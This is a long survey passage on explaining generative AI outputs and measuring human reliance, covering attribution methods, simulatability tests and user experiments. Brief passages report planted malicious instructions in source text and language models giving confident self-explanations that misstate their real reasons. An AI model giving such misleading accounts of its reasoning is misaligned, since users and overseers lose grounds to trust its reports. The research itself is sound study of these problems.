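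A model's performance on one task may also be a poor guide to its performance on the next. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, describe capabilities as uneven, so that a model may do very well on one task and fail on a similar one without the user noticing the change. The experiment with misleading confidence scores showed that people can keep separate levels of trust for different types of question, but its question types were few and easy to recognize.

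Classifier studies usually dealt with one medium at a time, such as highlighted words in a review or highlighted patches in a photo, but the doctor's chart and text affect each other. The flat-looking line seems to confirm the text's claim that kidney function is stable, although the same system produced both. An explanation of the text alone would not reveal the problem with the chart's axis. The single-medium assumption is probably the easiest of the eight to drop, because researchers can show people a chart and a text separately and together and compare the results.

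The last assumption is that the explanation is separate from the output. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) divides measures into those that assess the explanation itself and those that assess its effects. Researchers usually measure the effects by showing the explanation to some people and withholding it from others. But a language model often puts its reasons in the answer. If the summary contained "kidney function is stable, so the dose can stay the same", deleting the reason would also change the medical content.

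Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two options with a language model's help. The model's output may include arguments for both, recommend neither, or recommend one with varying confidence. If the person accepts an argument for one option but chooses the other, it is unclear whether they relied on the model. A language model's explanation of its own answer is also less independent of that answer than a LIME chart is of a classifier's prediction. Schneider notes that these explanations can contain the same kinds of invented facts and reasoning errors as the output they explain.

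### What programmers asked about generated code

The explanation methods from the classifier studies may also answer questions that users of generative systems ask less often. For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) held nine online workshops with 43 software engineers, data scientists and other technical staff at a large technology company. Each workshop covered one of three uses: translating code into another programming language, completing unfinished code, or turning a plain-English request into code.

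Participants saw code that real models had written. In the translation workshops, the code converted numbers to Roman numerals and contained a subtle bug, which the researchers pointed out. Participants then imagined themselves as a programmer called Alex and wrote down what Alex would want to know about the AI.

The researchers sorted the questions into 11 categories. The largest, with about 16% of the questions, covered what input the system could take or needed. One group asked whether Alex should write small functions that are easy to name or detailed documentation for complex ones. The next most common questions were about what the system could produce, how it worked overall, how well it performed and how to change the input to get better results.

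Feature attributions try to answer why the system produced a particular output, but questions about that ranked only seventh. In counterfactual simulation tests, people have to predict what the system would do with a different input, and questions about that ranked last. Counterfactual explanations do better by this standard, since they show how to change the input to get another result, and questions about that ranked fifth.

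Sun and colleagues suggest that input matters so much because users of generative systems write it themselves and the result depends heavily on it. In a typical classifier experiment, the researchers choose the input. This explanation seems good, but the study also used early systems that Sun and colleagues expected to be new to most software engineers, and people naturally start by asking what a new tool can do. The comparison with classifiers also relied on earlier lists of questions, not a second set of workshops.

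The workshops also showed that a confidence score is harder to interpret for code than for a label. Participants thought wavy underlines on uncertain lines would help them find poor code, but some wanted to know what the uncertainty was about. Code can be correct but slow, or fast but hard to understand and test. Alex could not tell from a single score which of these qualities to check.

### What remains when sampling is off

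Variability and open-endedness are separate problems, although many generative systems have both.

| | Same output each time | Output varies |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed list of answers** | Income classifier | Language model answering multiple-choice questions with sampling on |
| **Open-ended output** | Medical summary with sampling off | Medical summary with sampling on |

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the formula for how the temperature setting affects a token's probability:

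$$p_i=\frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{y_j/T}}$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the model's raw score for token *i*, *N* is the number of possible tokens and *T* is the temperature. If the earlier probabilities of 0.5 for "education", 0.3 for "hours" and 0.2 for "job" hold at a temperature of 1, the probability of "education" rises to 0.66 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.994 at 0.1. The formula is undefined at a temperature of 0, so the system picks the token with the highest score.

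Language-model services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which in theory fixes the output, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The main cause, according to a passage Willison quotes from it, is that server load varies. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts then diverge. Suiche, in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, reports that 1,000 identical requests in one Thinking Machines test produced 80 different outputs.

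Thinking Machines has published code that addresses this problem, but users of commercial services may have no way to turn sampling off. The model marketplace OpenRouter reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore the temperature setting.

If the doctor's system always gave the same output for the same input, a researcher could delete the old letter and know that any change in the summary came from deleting it. The other seven problems would remain. The summary would still be one of many possible texts, it would still contain a wrong dose and a debatable judgment, and there would still be no first answer from the doctor to compare it with. It would also be hard to predict because, as Goethals and colleagues note, small changes to a prompt can greatly change the output.

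When a language model answers multiple-choice questions with sampling on, its answer may vary between runs, but *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that checking whether two answers match and whether they are right is trivial. Researchers can run the model many times to measure how often it is right, or save one answer and show it to every participant. Open-endedness therefore seems to be a more serious problem than variation between runs for the methods used in classifier studies.

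Variation between outputs can even be useful. Some of the programmers in Sun and colleagues' workshops wanted to see several versions of the code, in case another suited them better. If nine of ten summaries gave the dose as 500 mg and one gave 1,000 mg, the doctor would know to check the dose. Comparing the summaries would not help if all ten contained the same mistake.

Classifiers were not completely stable either. Because LIME alters the input at random, two runs on the same prediction can produce different explanations. Retraining can also move the decision boundary. If retraining changed the constant in the toy income formula from −0.5 to −0.56, *p* for the man with 14 years of education and a 35-hour week would drop from 0.55 to 0.49, and his label would change to "below". But researchers could keep a classifier unchanged during an experiment and make LIME's explanations steadier by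 using more altered copies, without changing what counted as a right answer.

### Splitting text into checkable claims

One reply is that much generated text consists of claims that people can check one at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that researchers can still score code and answers to factual questions against established standards. They also note that the few experiments on reliance on language models mostly asked people to judge whether factual statements were true or false, which avoids most of the problems with open-ended output.

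Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that a model's calibration should become a main standard for evaluating language models. This is different from the calibration of people's trust, but their methods could supply the reliability figures that trust should match. Researchers can group answers that have the same meaning, split long texts into factual claims, and check whether the model's confidence in each claim matches how often such claims are true.

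Grouping answers by meaning separates differences in wording from doubt about the answer. Hu and colleagues define confidence as the estimated probability that one specific answer is correct, and uncertainty as how widely belief is spread over all possible answers. With two labels, 80% confidence in "above" leaves 20% for "below", so one number gives both confidence and uncertainty. But a language model might word the same correct diagnosis in ten ways, each with a low probability. Those low probabilities would reflect the choice of words, not doubt about the diagnosis.

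The summary has seven details that are easy to check: the patient's age, his two conditions, the drug, the dose, the dizziness and the date of the blood test. Only the dose is wrong, so the summary scores 86%. Researchers could measure overreliance by checking whether doctors correct the dose, as they measured whether people accepted a classifier's wrong label. The two ratios would be harder to use, because researchers would also need the doctor's own first answer for each detail.

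Checking claims also misses some of the most important faults, such as the missing allergy, which is not a claim, and the misleading axis, which displays correct readings. If the system had left out the dose as well, the score would have risen to six out of six, although the doctor would have learned less from the summary.

For tasks with many valid answers, Hu and colleagues propose comparing a large number of outputs with a reference distribution. A model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 should give each number about 10% of the time, but they report that GPT-4o, an older model, may answer "7" more than 60% of the time. This shows that calibration can make sense without one correct answer. But medical summaries have no such obvious reference distribution, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how researchers define it. The doctor also has only one summary to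 judge, so knowing that 1,000 summaries are suitably varied would not help her much.

*A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) uses a second, expert model as the reference, scoring each token by how typical it is of what that model would write. This requires no answer key, but a typical answer can be wrong, and the paper does not treat the expert model as a source of verified facts. If the expert model also does not account for the change in March, the old dose could still score as typical.

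People can also calibrate their trust without a score for every output. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students to match their checking to the tool and the task. It tells them to verify every reference that a model generates from memory, but only a 25% sample of the facts that a tool extracts directly from a paper. This adapts the older aim of trusting a system according to its reliability, but it works only where students have something to check the output against.

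### Reliance as a pattern of behavior

Even where researchers can score every claim, matching reliance to accuracy may not be enough. Karnatak and colleagues argue that a person may accept a correct output after examining the evidence or simply because it sounds confident. Measures of appropriate reliance count both as successes. Karnatak and colleagues want systems to make their limits clear, let people inspect and challenge the output, and give weight to people's own knowledge.

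This is a good objection, but it also applies to classifiers. Someone who copied the income classifier's correct answers without thinking would also have scored well. Karnatak and colleagues consider the problem especially serious for generative systems because fluent text resembles another person's testimony. They offer principles for judging when reliance is justified but no tested way to measure it.

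Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, reject the older framework, which treats reliance as a quantity to calibrate against a system's accuracy. They argue that reliance on generative AI is "a repertoire of qualitatively distinct behavioral patterns". A student may plan an essay with the AI, have it polish a few sentences, discuss ideas with it or let it write everything. The student has no single recommendation to accept, and the essay has no answer key.

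They also argue that the main concern has shifted from whether each decision is correct to how using AI affects people's thinking over time. They cite a randomized experiment in which writers with AI help improved their essay scores more than the comparison groups but learned no more than they did. A student who submits an excellent AI-written essay may have judged the system's reliability perfectly and still not learned what the assignment was meant to teach.

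This argument shows that accuracy is not the only standard, but calibration still matters because which pattern is sensible depends partly on how reliable the system is. A student needs to know that it may be fine to let an AI correct punctuation without checking its work, but not to let it supply references unchecked. Hossain and Nawmi themselves ask students in their questionnaire whether they verify facts and how often they question the AI's accuracy.

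How much accuracy matters depends on why someone is using the system. An experienced doctor who needs a summary before an appointment mainly needs it to be correct and complete. A medical student who has to learn how to read a patient's record could be worse off using the same system, even if its summary is flawless.

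## Explaining and predicting generated output

Researchers have adapted both feature attribution and simulation tests to generated text. In each case they had to replace the classifier's label with something else they could score, and the results depend heavily on what they chose.

### Turning text into a number

Feature attribution can only explain a single number, but a language model returns text, so researchers first need a function that turns the text into a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) call this function a scalarizer in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. The number can be the output's probability, its similarity to another output, or a score from a second model. Researchers can then use LIME or Shapley values much as they would with a classifier.

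In the earlier example, the doctor's summary gave a metformin dose of 1,000 mg, although the dose had been 500 mg since March. Suppose the patient's record contains an old letter with the higher dose and a March note with the lower one.

### The probability of the output

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, keep the generated text fixed and measure how probable it would have been if parts of the source material had been missing. For one statement in a response, the number to explain is

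$$f(v)=p(\text{statement}\mid \text{sources kept in } v,\ \text{question},\ \text{response so far})$$

where *v* is a list of ones and zeros showing which source sentences stay in. ContextCite computes this for random selections of sentences and converts each probability to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better. It then fits a linear model that sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

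With only two source sentences, there are four possible selections. The probabilities here are invented.

| Sentences kept | Probability of "1,000" as the dose | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Old letter only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| March note only | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Adding the old letter raises the log odds by 3.35 if the March note is present and by 4.39 if it isn't. The letter's weight in an ordinary linear regression is the average of these, 3.87, and the note's weight is −1.27. The doctor could see from these weights that the outdated dose came from the letter and that the note had made that dose less likely, but not by enough to prevent it.

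A real record has many more sentences, but usually only a few of them matter to any one statement. In one example, ContextCite needed 32 altered versions of a 98-sentence source. In tests on news summaries and question answering, it matched or beat several simpler methods at finding the sentences whose removal made the response less probable. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the source material, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. All of these tests were automatic, and a language model also did the verifying when the researchers studied whether the scores help to verify statements.

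The method explains only one exact wording, not the others the model might have written. Because the output omits the allergy, the method has no statement about it to score. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

Another difficulty comes from the "response so far" in the formula. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that each generated word is both an output and an input for the next word. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". In an experiment with 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution for the next word and the question received 25%. Concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered would be what Nguyen calls the self-attribution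 fallacy.

ContextCite gives no credit to earlier words in the response, but they still affect the probability. If the summary had given the dose as 1,000 mg in its first sentence, the model could copy it from there later. Removing the letter would then barely change the probability of the second mention, so the letter would get a low score for a mistake it had caused. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats a related case, in which a model writes intermediate thoughts before its answer and those thoughts can also receive credit.

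### Similarity to another output

When only the text is available, researchers can measure how much it changes when they change the prompt. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, remove or replace words in the prompt, run the model on each altered version, and compare the new outputs with the original. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one text's words into the other's when words with similar meanings lie close together. They then fit a linear model:

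$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_j w_j\bigl(\theta_0+\theta^{\top}z_j-\Delta_j\bigr)^2,\qquad w_j=e^{-(\delta_j/\sigma)^2}$$

Here Δ*ⱼ* is the distance between the outputs and *zⱼ* records which prompt words were kept. The weight *wⱼ* falls as the distance δ*ⱼ* between the altered and original prompts grows, and σ controls how fast it falls. The coefficients θ give each word's influence. This is LIME with the distance between outputs in place of a class probability. *TokenSHAP* (2024) adapts Shapley values in the same way, using the similarity between the response to some of the prompt's words and the response to all of them.

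The method also works for images because it needs only a way to measure the distance between outputs. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) applies it to image editing by changing words in instructions such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing" and comparing the edited images.

A single distance doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. Suppose deleting the old letter changes the summary's sentence to "He takes 500 mg of metformin twice a day." The old and new sentences contain 10 different words between them and share 8, an overlap of 0.80. Now suppose another alteration produces "His metformin dose is 1,000 mg, taken twice daily." This means the same as the original sentence, but the overlap is only 4 out of 14, or 0.29. Measured this way, a harmless rewording counts as a much bigger change than halving the dose. Measures based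 on meaning should handle the rewording better, but they too reduce every kind of difference to one number.

Sampling is also a problem because the same prompt can produce different outputs. Dehghani and colleagues therefore check whether each distance is larger than expected by chance and discard those that aren't.

The gSMILE paper evaluates its method on three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Llama 3.1. One of its measures, called faithfulness, is the correlation between the models' attribution scores and their published benchmark results. Three models provide very little evidence, and a high correlation would only show that more accurate models get better attribution scores, not that the highlighted words caused the output.

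Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated explanations with both automatic tests and human participants. In the automatic tests, some similarity measures gave much the same explanations as the model's own probabilities, so not having access to those probabilities may not matter much. In the human evaluation, people perceived some methods as more faithful than others that had looked equivalent in the automatic tests. But participants were judging how faithful the explanations seemed, and in Hase and Bansal's experiment with classifiers, people's ratings of explanations did not predict how well they could anticipate the model's output.

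### A second classifier's score

Goethals and colleagues run the same prompt many times and use a classifier to score each output for one property, such as negative sentiment. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a minimal set of words or sentences that, when masked, brings the outputs' combined score below a chosen threshold. For "Create a horrible short story about a dog", the explanation was "horrible". Without that word, the average sentiment of 100 stories by GPT-2, an early language model, rose above zero, though many stories were still negative.

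This approach can explain the missing allergy. Suppose a classifier checks each summary for allergies, and deleting the old letter lowers the omission rate from 30% to 10%. The letter counts as an explanation if the doctor's threshold is 15%, but at a threshold of 5% the search continues with larger sets of sentences. The explanation covers only the property the classifier checks, and the classifier's mistakes carry over to it.

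Masking words to explain an output can also produce apparent effects that are due to chance. Goethals and colleagues had two models each write ten news stories per headline and used a classifier to judge the stories' political leaning. The classifier rated stories from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" as right-leaning in 8 of 10 runs. With "RFK" masked, the figure for one of the models was 3 of 10. Even if masking had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, and the algorithm tries every word in the headline, which makes finding such a difference by chance more likely. For the other model, masking the word "to" lowered the figure to 1 of 10. That drop is harder to attribute to chance, but it is still hard to see why masking "to" would cause it.

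Taken together, the explanations contained real information. Goethals and colleagues identified the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the headlines, then found 100 new headlines containing many of them. These produced right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%. A developer looking for patterns over many prompts could therefore use the method with more confidence than a user who wants to understand one output. The researchers did not test the method on users but call for studies that do.

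Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) argue in *CELL your Model* that any score that means something to the user will work, even if it doesn't come from a classifier. Their explanations show a slightly altered prompt whose response contradicts the original response or is less preferable.

### Simulation tests on yes-or-no questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted the counterfactual simulation test to language models' explanations of their own answers. They avoided the problem of open-ended output by using questions with two possible answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible but misleading, because a reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, and GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

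For each explanation, language models wrote ten related questions. Crowd workers then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Precision, the share of these implied answers that the model actually gave, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. As a check, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

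People's opinions of an explanation were again a poor indicator of its precision. Plausibility ratings correlated with precision at 0.02 at most, although different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues warn that training models to write explanations people like may therefore not make them more precise.

The study had no round without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the 80% came from them. Hase and Bansal's test included such a round, as do *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). In the latter, both human users and language models make the predictions. In comparisons summarized in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the reasoning a model wrote before its answer was considerably more useful for prediction than feature attributions put into words.

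### Predicting what an output will contain

Chen and colleagues saw that their test would not work for summaries, because a person could understand the model perfectly and still write a different summary. They suggested having people pick the model's real output from a set of fakes. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used predictions of which items an output will contain, ignoring the wording.

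They used two tasks, summarizing news articles and answering medical questions from a Taiwanese health website. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an output and an explanation, such as that a summary should include the key event and any quotes. It then wrote three new inputs to which the explanation might apply, and split the explanation into separate items. An input counts as simulatable if all the relevant items are present in it. The two scores are

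$$\text{generality}=1-\mathbb{E}_{x'\neq x''}\bigl[\alpha(x',x'')\bigr],\qquad \text{precision}=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\frac{|\{a\in e:\ a\in M(x')\}|}{|\{a\in e\}|}\right]$$

where *x*′ and *x*″ are simulatable inputs, α is the similarity between two of them, *a* is an item in the explanation *e*, and *M*(*x*′) is the model's output for the new input. Generality is high when an explanation applies to very different inputs. Precision is the average share of the explanation's items that appear in the new outputs.

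Suppose an explanation lists the main event, the number of people affected and a quote from an official. Three new articles contain all three items, and the similarities between pairs of articles are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Generality is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. If one summary contains all three items, another leaves out only the quote, and the third contains only the event, precision is (3/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, or 0.67.

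Two groups of three students checked which items appeared in the inputs and outputs.

| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | After the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

For news, 74 of the 76 new inputs were simulatable, compared with only 52 of 90 for medicine. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that explanations work better for skill-based tasks than for knowledge-based ones.

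That may be right, but the medical scores have other possible causes. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of those for news. A new medical question can also repeat all the old symptoms and add a detail that should change the advice. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone with chest pain during exercise who mentions a new high-caffeine supplement. Good advice would now be to stop taking the supplement, but the test would count this departure from the earlier suggestions as a failure of the explanation.

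By contrast, the news scores may be too high, because anyone would expect a news summary to include the key event even without an explanation. There was no round without explanations for comparison. The students checked for items that a reader of the explanation would presumably expect, but never made predictions themselves. Precision also doesn't measure what an explanation leaves out. An explanation that listed only the key event would score 1.0 if every summary included that event, even if the rest of each summary was surprising.

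Splitting output into items is still a useful advance because it lets people, in principle, predict what a long text will contain without guessing its wording. Repeating the study with real predictions and a round without explanations would show whether self-explanations help.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. Limpijankit and colleagues also ran a larger automatic test that used GPT-4 Turbo in place of the students. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model they tried, reached a precision of 0.93 on news when it explained first and 0.84 when it explained afterwards. On medical questions it scored 0.48 and 0.66 respectively, hardly better than GPT-4 at 0.46 and 0.65. More recent studies test much stronger models but have mostly returned to answers that are easy to score.

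### Whether self-explanations give the real reasons

A self-explanation can be factually correct but misdescribe how the model produced its output, as in the Casablanca example. Nobody can look up a language model's reasons, so most of these tests check whether its explanations fit its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs, much as LIME's linear model has to match a classifier's output near one case. The paper reports that self-explanations do help observers make these predictions.

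*Would this change your answer?* (2026) got a less favorable result. Five language models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted how two Qwen models would respond to altered inputs. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. Explanations from specially trained versions of the Qwen models helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. The paper suggests that the two studies' results may differ because their tasks did.

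It's unclear whether human readers would be more like the weak observers or the strong ones. Language models are also imperfect substitutes for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanation, which would make a good explanation appear useless. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tries to prevent one shortcut, always predicting the correct answer, by telling the observer that the model makes mistakes.

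In another kind of test, a model has to edit an input so that its own answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models succeed more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Their edits generally stayed close to the original text. The trend can't continue for long, since five doublings would add 60 points. Larger models may also succeed more often partly because they are better at the tasks. A model that reliably recognizes a negative review can change its answer by turning a positive review into a negative one, without any special knowledge of how it judges reviews.

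Even an explanation that predicts well can give the wrong reason. Suppose a system explains that it left out the allergy because the entry was old, when it actually tends to miss anything on the last page. If old entries are usually on the last page, the explanation will correctly predict most omissions. Only a test with an old entry on the first page, or a recent one on the last, would reveal the mistake. The false explanation might be good enough for a doctor whose records all have the same layout, but it would lead a developer trying to fix the problem to look in the wrong place.

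### Predicting where a model will succeed

People often choose tasks for a model based on what they have seen it do, without any explanation. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalize from one answer to the next. Survey participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from school subjects and law to logic puzzles.

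For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one, and their generalizations were regular enough for a small language model to predict. Some of their inferences were badly wrong. For example, people who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could also do basic arithmetic, but when the researchers gave both questions to Llama-2 70B, it answered only the economics problem correctly.

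This kind of mistake can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People may use the first only for arithmetic, where it is always right. If they trust the second with all three and use it equally often for each, it will be wrong a third of the time.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them with people's estimated beliefs. For one question, the score is

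$$\ell_\alpha(y,b)=yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where *b* is the belief that the model will be right, *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is how much more a wrong answer counts. The researchers rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. Each α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so a 99% threshold means that α is 99.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
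|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes had minor consequences and worst when they had very serious ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident.

The evidence for that is weak. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the scores imply that people gave GPT-4 an average chance of about 62% of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca about 61%. The comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, and a gap this small could be due to chance. GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold may not show much about generalization either. If everyone always gave the model a 62% chance of being right, a model with 80% accuracy would score 0.572 and one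 with 35% accuracy would score 0.464, close to the figures for GPT-4 and Alpaca.

The table seems to show mainly that people could barely predict which questions a model would get right. This is less surprising given that they had seen only one answer from an unnamed model. The beliefs in the comparison were also predictions by the small language model trained on the survey, not reports from people who had used GPT-4 or Alpaca. Regular users see many answers and can learn a particular model's weak points, though they may have to start again when a new version replaces it.

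## Experiments on when people follow a language model's answers

After choosing a task for a model, people still have to decide whether to accept its answer. Most researchers still use the advice-taking experiment to study that decision, but limit it to questions with one right answer, which lets them score acceptance much as they did with classifiers. They vary what the language model adds to its answer, such as supporting text, links and expressions of doubt.

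Most of these experiments show people the model's answer immediately, because few could answer the questions unaided. Since people don't give their own answer first, researchers instead usually measure the agreement rate, which is how often people agree with the model, separately for its right and wrong answers.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study of 16 people using ChatGPT with GPT-4o in June 2024. The participants thought aloud while answering three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, and could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13. People agreed with 33 of the right replies and 9 of the wrong ones. They then repeated the same questions with suggested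 follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. Only 3 of 47 final answers changed, but people became more confident in 19 cases.

Explanations, contradictions that people noticed, and links to sources seemed to affect whether they accepted an answer. Over both rounds, people gave the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of these cases they had checked a source. Nine of the 16 participants believed that ChatGPT's explanations, the details that supported its answers, at least partly described how it had reached those answers.

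The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions that had two possible answers each. For each question, they saw one prepared response from a fictional model called Theta. Its answer was either right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links. Each person saw all eight combinations once. GPT-4o had written the text, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. People could open the links but could not search the web themselves.

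| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with incorrect bare answers more often than with correct ones because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answers to these questions tended to sound more plausible.

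Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The 11.0-point rise for right answers is fairly clear. The rise for wrong answers was only 4.6 points, or about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the responses as independent, so it would not be convincing by itself. People's ratings are stronger evidence that explanations made mistakes harder to notice. On a seven-point scale for how well a response justified its answer, explained answers without sources scored 5.52 when right and 5.51 when wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% wanted to ask one after a bare answer, compared with 28% after an explained answer.

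Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. However, 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open any. Part of this gap may be because more careful people open links. Most people who opened a link still answered incorrectly, even though the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up from 68.2% to 76.9%.

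Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not (p = 0.002). The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three wrong answers may have been less believable for other reasons. Comparing agreement on the same questions with and without the contradiction would settle this. Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, people usually accepted an answer whose explanation disproved it.

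### Explanations compared with the original text

Two experiments compared reading a model's explanation of an answer with checking the material behind it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers, 16 in each of five groups, judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players tried to write statements that would fool others. For each claim, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, read ten Wikipedia passages and explained whether the claim was true. It was right on 78% of the 200 claims.

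| What people saw with the claim | People correct when the model was right | People correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| The model's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, but they spent 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 with passages. When the model was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than they would have by guessing. Showing the passages alongside the explanation did not reliably help, although people then spent as long on each claim as those who had only the passages.

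Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, the model labeled a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding about contradictions, although neither study assigned contradictions at random.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a more practical task, checking data that an AI had extracted from articles. Their 162 participants judged 15 answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found. The answers came from three articles on wildlife conservation, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the full article, one saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and one saw an explanation by GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The last two rows of the table are not in the study. They are calculated from its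 averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), but the kinds of mistake people made differed greatly. People shown explanations accepted most of the errors, while those shown passages caught more errors but also rejected more good answers. The differences were greatest for answers that combined information from several parts of the article.

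The explanations were probably more misleading than a real checking tool's would be. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. The AI sometimes argued against a wrong answer despite this instruction. A model asked to look for mistakes might have helped people more.

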